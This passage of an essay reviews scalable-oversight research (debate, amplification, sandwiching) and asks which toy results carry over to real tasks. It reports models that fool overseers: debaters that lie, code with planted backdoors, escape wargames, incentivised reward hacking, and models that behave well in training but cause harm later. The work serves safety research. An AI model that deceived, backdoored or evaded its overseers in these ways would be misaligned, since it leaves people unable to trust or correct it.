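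Splitting the book also lost information. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only that section and summarized it as a marriage proposal. The researchers supplied summaries of earlier sections to reduce such mistakes. Those summaries can't help when a detail becomes important only later, as in a mystery, or when a love affair develops through many small signs, each too minor to include in a summary of its section.

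### People who each see part of a problem

Ought, a research organization that studied decomposition, ran its experiments with people instead of models. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes one from late 2018 in which programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns. Each player was new to the problem and inherited earlier players' notes and code. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. One problem passed through 41 people with a one-line bug in its code that nobody fixed.

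The result looks worse than it is, because some of the chains had little time. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, or an average of 72 minutes per problem, but fifteen of the chains had at most five players and so stopped within 50 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans ran no controlled comparison with people working alone, and conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient.

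One player recalled making the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that could be understood without the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On a few other problems, reading the notes took the full ten minutes.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge estimated how likely one step was to hold, and an argument passed only if the judges' combined estimates favoured every step.

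Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the system was right about 69% of 49 claims. It accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. However, Ought chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing the results, and choosing it the same way gave 55% with no argument. Two other rules gave 59% and 55% with the full arguments. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Quotations alone gave 65%, and the data don't show whether adding subclaims worked better.

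Accurate short quotations could still mislead. An expert supported the false claim that a film was about high-school activists by quoting phrases that called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could refute the claim. Some true claims also failed because the review made its point over whole paragraphs, not in one sentence.

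The 2018 experiments could not have shown this kind of loss, because X read the complete list of facts before answering any subquestion. X still had all the facts when a question was split.

### Debating about hidden pixels

Debate also has an algorithmic example. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many primes there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to split her total into a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one count must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that count in the same way. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

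Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect players, a fast judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. The argument about primes works only if Bob finds the false half every time. When an opponent can't do that, debate runs into the obfuscated arguments problem.

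Their experiment was much simpler. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits from a few bright pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% with four. This network judged debates about images it couldn't see. One debater named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing bright pixels. The judge chose whichever digit fitted the pixels better. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar was counted as the winner on an image if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

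The exact rules made a large difference. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. These lies probably worked because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by pointing to a dark spot where an 8 would be bright.

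Neither debater could lie about a pixel. The debaters were search programs, not trained networks, and could try out thousands of continuations on the judge itself. The result therefore concerns near-perfect players with evidence they could not fake. Irving and colleagues wanted to study debaters that reason better than the judge, but few systems could do that in 2018, so they used debaters that knew more than the judge.

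### Debating about a story

Reading comprehension tasks let researchers hide information from people in much the same way. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write one argument for the correct answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text then chose between the answers, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but this didn't help either.

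A year later, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got the opposite result on questions from the same collection. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, list three differences that Michael and colleagues used to explain this:

- The judges couldn't read the story at all and relied on passages that the debaters quoted. In the earlier experiments, they had a short time to read it.
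- The judges could question the debaters.
- A debate continued until the judge chose to end it.

All three changed at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Later work with language models suggests that hiding the story from the judge mattered. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarize earlier studies in which debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the passage. They infer that some of the benefit came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking of arguments. They also report that letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference in their own preliminary tests or in Khan and colleagues' 2024 experiments.

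These studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert or model argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate, while debate helped when the evidence was hidden. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges and extended the comparison to mathematics, code, logic and questions involving images. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks.

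The digit experiment was therefore a fairly good guide to debates about hidden stories, because in both cases the judge lacked evidence that the debaters could show but not invent. It was a poorer guide to debates about mathematics and code, where the judge may have all the evidence and still be unable to tell what follows from it.

### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic running the same model then agreed or disagreed with the answer and argued its case, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Neither version made a model defend an answer it had not chosen.

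| Task | Stronger model (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points |
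| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points |

The gains are in macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers equally. The two small differences could be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points.

The difference in problem-solving skill doesn't explain which pairs benefited. Among the three code pairs, the one with the widest gap, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just noting the disagreement. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

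Most of the benefit came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. On these problems, one independent critique helped judges nearly as much as a debate did. As with algorithmic toy tasks, a program can check every answer, and the researchers leave open whether the same conditions matter on tasks where no program can.

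### Judges who know what the model thinks

In a standard consultancy experiment, always believing the consultant gives the judge the right answer only half the time, which leaves debate plenty of room to do better. In ordinary use, a good model is right far more often, and the person checking it usually knows which answer it gave. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied whether simple oversight methods still help people under these conditions.

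In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered questions outside their expertise. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who simply accepted its answers would score 75%. Everyone could talk to the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments made no difference to overall accuracy, although it did help on questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Since those were only a quarter of the questions, a gain on them could easily fail to show up in overall accuracy.

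In the second study, participants checked GPT-4's long answers by searching online, and one group also had research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiments, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. One explanation is that successful participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it would stop helping as models improve.

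The judge in the digit experiment had no such bias. It compared two digits using the pixels, without information about which one a generally reliable model had predicted.

### Success rates in four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They estimated how often oversight would succeed when the model was 400 Elo points stronger in general ability than the overseer. In chess, a player with a 400-point Elo lead should win about ten games in eleven.

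| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after reading the arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that the stronger model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play each game and fitted lines showing how skill in each role rose with general ability. They calculated these success rates from the lines, not directly from the share of games won. Each rate is for a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one and every step has to succeed.

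Debate did best partly because generally stronger models were more accurate judges but not more persuasive debaters. This held on three of the four question sets, but on the fourth neither role improved much. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than overseers. Stronger attackers more often produced flaws that worked, but those flaws were no harder for overseers to spot.

The researchers first tried their method on an algorithmic toy task. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can win on their next turn, because the opponent must leave the count between 17 and 20. The weakest models played about equally badly, stronger models did steadily better, and improvement stopped once models found the winning strategy. In the game Mafia, skill rose roughly in a straight line over the models tested. The toy game was useful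 for checking the method, but a curve fitted to it would have predicted the wrong pattern for Mafia, which has no simple winning strategy that limits how much better models can get.

### Handwritten digits again in 2026

Debate needs at least one debater to argue for the truth, an assumption newer protocols try to avoid. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) prove that an overseer can efficiently check a single untrusted model if changing a small share of the human judgements behind the final answer would not change that answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026) makes such checks more efficient. The overseer returns the model to a saved state before each question, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit the others.

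To test this, the researchers went back to the 2018 design and trained a network to recognize digits from six pixels. The overseer had to check a claim that this network would give a particular answer on most of up to 67 million partial views of an image, and needed to look up only about 76 of the network's answers. The 2018 test measured how often honesty won, whereas this one measured how much work the overseer saved.

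The paper acknowledges the test's limits. The researchers chose the pixels at random and used only images on which the vote wasn't close. An overseer could also have estimated the majority vote without any protocol by sampling about 76 views. The method is meant for longer computations in which later steps depend on earlier answers, but the experiment didn't include any. The test therefore doesn't show that realistic questions are as tolerant of a few wrong judgements as the protocol requires.

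*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) addresses a different gap by allowing for an overseer who makes mistakes. Every extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to be rejected. Ought's judges faced the same difficulty when one doubtful step could make a whole argument fail.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ran simulations on very hard science and general-knowledge questions, with a second language model as the overseer. Answers the overseer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the simulations couldn't measure how often human checkers make mistakes, a rate the theory requires.

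### Which features carried over

The toy result that carried over best was the honest debater's advantage when the judge lacks evidence that debaters can reveal but not fake. It appeared with the pixels of an image and again with stories that the judge couldn't read. Decomposition also remained useful for supervision, since people could help train a model on whole novels without reading them.

The subproblems were no longer cleanly separated. Both the novels and the film reviews contained information that belonged to no single part, so the overall result could be wrong even when the work on each part was correct. Errors also mattered more as they moved up the tree of summaries than in the 2018 permutation task, where each level lost only a little accuracy.

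Little evidence so far suggests that extra depth helps, although depth is central to the theory of both methods. A second round of arguments didn't help human judges in 2022, and rebuttals didn't help model judges in 2026. Ought couldn't tell whether an extra level of subclaims improved on quotations alone, and training on the upper levels of the book summaries produced no measurable improvement. The longer debates of Michael and colleagues may be an exception. These results don't refute the theory, because it assumes perfect players. The digit experiment came close to meeting that assumption only because a search program could test its moves on the judge thousands of times before making them.

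## Which inferences from toy results are sound, and which tests allow stronger ones?

The 2018 digit debates turned out to be a fair guide to debates about hidden stories but a poor guide to debates about code, and researchers could not have predicted this from the digit scores alone. To judge in advance whether a toy result will carry over to a real task, they have to work out which conditions produced the result and whether the real task shares them.

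### "It worked on the toy, so it can work in reality"

A success on a toy task proves that a method can work under the conditions tested. In the five tasks of Christiano and colleagues, a network stayed accurate while training on answers it helped to produce. This refutes the argument, reasonable in 2018, that such training must drift into nonsense. But the overseer in these tasks never erred and could look up basic facts, and the subanswers settled the question, so the results don't show what happens when any of these conditions is missing.

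Suppose an accounting firm wants an AI to audit company accounts. Its researchers first use amplification to train a small network to add up the payments in a ledger. The overseer program splits each ledger in half, asks for two subtotals and adds them. The network gets 99.9% of totals right, so the firm uses the same method, now with human overseers, to train a model to look for fraud. In one company, a manager pays a fake supplier in March, and the supplier returns the money as a consulting fee in October. Each half of the ledger looks normal. The model answers both subquestions correctly, the overseer concludes there was no fraud, and the firm trains the model on that conclusion.

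The toy result was correct, but it depended on being able to compute a total from two subtotals. Fraud detection lacks this property, because a ledger can contain fraud even when neither half shows any on its own. The firm could have noticed this by writing down why sums are easy to split. Its result did support a more modest plan, such as using the method to total expenses by category.

The inference is safer when the test changes only one thing about the real situation. *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis* (2026) deals with security models that people correct only rarely, after a serious incident. No benchmark covers this situation, so the researchers replaced the person with a stronger model and kept the corrections rare, accurate and spread over several rounds. They conjecture that methods that work with this teacher should also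 work with people. It is clear where this could go wrong, since people may make different mistakes from a stronger model.

### "It failed on the toy, so it will fail in reality"

A failure on a toy task carries over to a real task only if the real task contains whatever made the toy task hard and the real model lacks the resources, such as pretraining or tools, that would have helped the toy model.

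Suppose researchers use amplification to train a small network from scratch to check whether a staff rota books anyone twice. The network succeeds with 20 shifts but fails with 40 because it loses track of who is already working. The researchers conclude that the method could never train a model to check a hospital's rota of 2,000 shifts. The first condition holds, since a hospital can also book a nurse twice. But the second doesn't, because a language model with a programming environment can write a few lines of code to compare every pair of shifts. The toy failure is therefore almost no evidence about whether the method would work for the hospital's rota.

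The network could also fail because the overseer program doesn't account for night shifts running into the next morning. The program then approves a nurse for both Monday night and Tuesday morning, and the network learns to do the same. A larger model may have learned in pretraining when night shifts end, but every label involving one would train it to ignore this. Pretraining could still offer some protection, since the large students in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments did override some of their supervisors' mistakes. But if human overseers make the same mistake, this failure is much more likely to carry over than the first one.

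As with multiplication, training the same network on true answers would help tell the two cases apart. If it then handles night shifts correctly, the fault was in the labels, and a stronger model would be trained on those same labels.

### Two views of simplified problems

Paul Christiano has argued that simple versions of the alignment problem are worth studying even if they turn out to be impossible to solve. His example, in *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, is an imaginary box that takes a program for scoring strings of n bits and finds the string with the highest score, using only as much computation as running the program n times. With n = 50, trying every string would take about a quadrillion runs, but the box uses only as much computation as 50 runs.

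Someone could build a capable and dangerous AI by using the box twice. They would first use it to find a program that predicts what the AI's sensors will report, including a reward signal, and then use it to find a way of acting that earns a high reward. Christiano asks whether the box could also produce an AI that is about as capable but still responds to human instructions.

If it couldn't, he would consider this only "slightly bad news" for machine learning. The box delivers a finished result, whereas ordinary training changes a network in small steps, which lets iterated amplification use the current network to help set the target for the next step. He would be more pessimistic if researchers also failed at an easier version, in which the dangerous AI is extremely slow because it has to search through every string.

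He argues that an impossibility proof could still be useful because it would show what a solution to the harder problem must do differently. It would also give researchers practice with such proofs and some idea of whether one could ever convince a sceptic. These benefits don't depend on success in the toy case predicting success in the real one.

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) argues for realistic tasks. Her main example is GPT-3, which had learned from a vast amount of medical text but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user. She calls a model "narrowly superhuman" if it has the potential to outperform some group of people at a particular task. The challenge is for those people to get the model's best advice and know that they have it. Shortest path would not meet her criteria, because people can write an algorithm for what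 they want.

Cotra expects work on large models to scale up better than work on games and other small artificial settings, partly because it forces researchers to deal with details they couldn't have foreseen, such as how to choose and train judges, word the questions and combine conflicting ratings. Later experiments support her on this point. The summary that mistook an invitation to dance for a marriage proposal was of a real novel, and judges' excessive trust in GPT-4 showed up only when the judges were people.

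She concedes that such work may not reveal a model that behaves well in training because it knows it is being trained, then causes harm later. She expects milder forms of this behavior to appear first, and thinks researchers would learn more from studying them in large models than in small artificial settings.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cotra also supports theoretical work, and reports that Christiano thinks her kind of project is important, though not the best use of his own time. Simplified tasks are good for testing a precisely stated claim, while realistic ones are better for finding problems that nobody has thought of.

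### Sandwiching

On a realistic task, it may be impossible to tell whether oversight worked. Cotra proposed sandwiching to get around this. It uses tasks that specialists can do but that neither the model nor non-specialists can do reliably on their own. The non-specialists try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who judge the result at the end.

Bowman and colleagues turned this into a detailed experimental design. In one example, people with no medical training try to make a model give only appropriate health advice, without consulting doctors or medical literature. Once these participants are satisfied, specialists compare the model with one trained under their own supervision. If the participants' model falls short, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. They aim to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that specialists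 eventually become unnecessary.

Their own experiment was simpler. Participants could talk to a 52-billion-parameter model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced specialists. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read the story.

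| Correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Estimate for experts (for QuALITY, readers without a time limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model outperformed both the model and people alone, but the experiment had several limitations. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers could not do. The results exclude two of the ten participants, who scored far higher than the others without help and also beat the model. When the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was still wrong on 19% of MMLU questions and 12% of QuALITY questions.

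The MMLU gain may not have required any checking of the model's work if, as Recchia and colleagues suspect, participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. In an invented example, people know 40% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, while the model gets 70% of the questions they know and 60% of the others. People alone would score 55%, the model alone 64%, and people using this strategy 76%. These scores are close to the actual MMLU results, although nobody in the example evaluates an argument. If the model improved to 95% on both kinds of question, the strategy would score 97%, and its advantage over the model alone would shrink from 12 points to 2.

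The link between longer MMLU conversations and wrong answers fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Recchia and colleagues found no such link for QuALITY, where participants had little prior knowledge of the stories. Many participants asked the model for quotations and checked them against the text. The QuALITY result is therefore better evidence of oversight, even though MMLU looks more like specialist work.

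A sandwiching experiment should therefore also include people who just accept the model's answer. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who talked to the model without first reading arguments for both answers scored 69%, but would have scored 75% by accepting its answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who only heard a leading model defend its chosen answer.

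Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-specialists want a piece of software but can't fully specify it or reliably check the result. An expert who didn't help produce it then evaluates how well it matches what they wanted.

### When no specialist knows the answer

Sandwiching stops working when no specialist can reliably judge the model's work. Leike (2023) writes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a good test task should come from the real world, be too hard for people to evaluate directly, and have a known answer, but that real tasks this hard seldom have one. Algorithmic toy tasks have known answers, but they don't come from the real world and people can evaluate them directly, though hiding information from the overseer can imitate the difficulty.

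He recommends damaging a real answer on purpose, a solution he credits to William Saunders, one of Evans's co-authors. Researchers take a model's response to a real request and introduce a subtle flaw. They may not know how good the original was, but they know the altered version is worse. They then show each evaluator one version at random, with or without AI assistance, and measure whether the assistance helps people find the flaw. The flaws have to look natural, or evaluators may learn to spot signs of editing instead of mistakes.

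In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike said that OpenAI's experiments should have measured whether judges could tell good answers from bad ones, but often measured something else. In one experiment, OpenAI trained a model to criticize code, using bugs that people had inserted. The model's criticisms became more helpful, and it missed fewer of these bugs. But when people used the model to judge whether programs worked, their judgments improved so little that the difference could have been chance. Measuring only helpfulness would have made the experiment look like a clear success.

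In another experiment, OpenAI trained one model to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems and a second to write convincing wrong ones, while a small model tried to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions. When OpenAI rewarded a model only for correct answers, people became worse at judging its work. These results made Leike more optimistic about using small models in place of people in such experiments. But the model trained to write checkable solutions solved far fewer problems than it could have, so a test also has to measure how much a method reduces a model's performance.

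These tests include a model that is trying to defeat the overseer only if researchers build one in. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* does this in a simplified sandwiching experiment by rewarding the model for a high score from the overseer and a low score from a more reliable reference overseer. This gives the model an incentive to find work that seems good but isn't, so researchers don't have to invent the deceptions themselves.

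Researchers can also use partial answers to estimate a model's accuracy. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), each specialist can only rule out an answer. Suppose a patient has one of five conditions, and a heart specialist can say only that it isn't the heart condition. If each of the four wrong answers is equally likely to be the one ruled out, a wrong diagnosis will match it a quarter of the time. A model that gives the ruled-out answer in 5% of cases is then wrong in about 20%.

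Bowkis and colleagues propose two stand-ins. One is tasks that a specialist can judge, though a whole field can share a mistake, as physicists did about the aether. The other is finished research that the model hasn't seen, where later results may have settled questions that specialists disagreed about at the time. Researchers could get more examples by using older models, which have seen less of the literature. Tests on finished research still favour questions that somebody managed to answer.

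For models more capable than the best human experts, Cotra suggests giving both ordinary people and experts the best available AI assistance and checking whether they produce models that behave alike. If a method works for people at several levels of ability, she sees no particular reason why it should stop working just above the highest level. This is an extrapolation, like expecting a network that handles 64 points to handle 65, and a strategic model might behave differently once nobody could catch it. Testing several gaps in ability between overseer and model, as Engels and colleagues did, at least shows whether oversight is already getting worse as the gap widens.

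### Toy tasks with a realistic flaw

The 2018 tasks could also have been much more informative. In 2019, Evans and colleagues suggested training one model on many kinds of decomposition, using school mathematics problems written partly in words. One problem sets j = −5 − 28 and asks whether (j/6) × (−14) is a composite number. The model has to find that j is −33, calculate that the expression equals 77, and notice that 77 is 7 × 11. These steps answer three different kinds of question, whereas each 2018 model mostly split a problem into smaller versions of itself.

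A program could supply the decompositions at first, with people taking over later. Evans and colleagues would also test larger numbers than those in training and add noise to the training data. They include a useful comparison with a model that learns to write out the decomposition as well as the answer, but without amplification. If that model did as well as the amplified one, the benefit would come from the extra information in the decompositions, not from the training loop.

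Researchers could also give a toy task one of the flaws of real oversight while keeping its answer key. Richard Möhn's unfinished project aimed to do this with overseer mistakes. In permutation powering, suppose the overseer program omits the extra application of σ when the exponent is odd. It then computes σ<sup>2</sup> when asked for σ<sup>3</sup>, σ<sup>4</sup> when asked for σ<sup>6</sup>, and σ<sup>32</sup> when asked for σ<sup>63</sup>. Of the exponents from 2 to 63, it gets only 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 right. X could still learn this rule perfectly. Its answers would then match all its labels, so the curriculum would keep advancing and training would show no sign of the error.

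Splitting the same question in two ways could expose the mistake. With the permutation from the earlier example, the faulty rule answers σ<sup>7</sup>(1) with σ<sup>4</sup>(1), which is 8. If the overseer instead asks X for σ<sup>3</sup> and then σ<sup>4</sup>, X applies σ six times and the answer is 4. The correct answer is 7, so both answers are wrong, but because they disagree, the overseer can tell that at least one is wrong. An experiment could vary how often the program makes this mistake, compare it with random mistakes at the same rate, and count how many of each the second split catches.

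Researchers could add incomplete decompositions just as easily. In wildcard search, the overseer could overlook one in ten of the half-patterns it should ask about. After six rounds of splitting, its questions would cover on average 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%, of the strings. X reads the whole list of values, so researchers could let the overseer ask X what the overseer had missed and measure how much of the loss this recovers. This would be a small version of the transit problem, where nobody can be sure that the list of subquestions is complete.

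Testing correlated subanswers requires a task whose correct answer is a probability. Suppose a hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false, and two reports, each right 90% of the time, both list it as true. If the reports are independent, the odds that it is true are 81 to 1, a probability of about 98.8%. If one is a copy of the other, the odds are only 9 to 1, or 90%. The program that generates the reports can compute the right probability because it controls whether one is a copy, while the overseer has to find that out by asking. Bowkis and colleagues suggest related tests on real material, such as having AI agents predict sets of correlated events.

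Tests like these show how much of a flaw a method can tolerate, and a separate study can measure how much of that flaw real overseers have. Suppose a toy experiment found that training works as long as the overseer repeats the same mistake on fewer than 5% of questions. Researchers could then measure how often people repeat a mistake when they split up contracts or transit plans. They would have a specific reason to expect problems if the rate were 15%, and one less reason for doubt if it were 1%.
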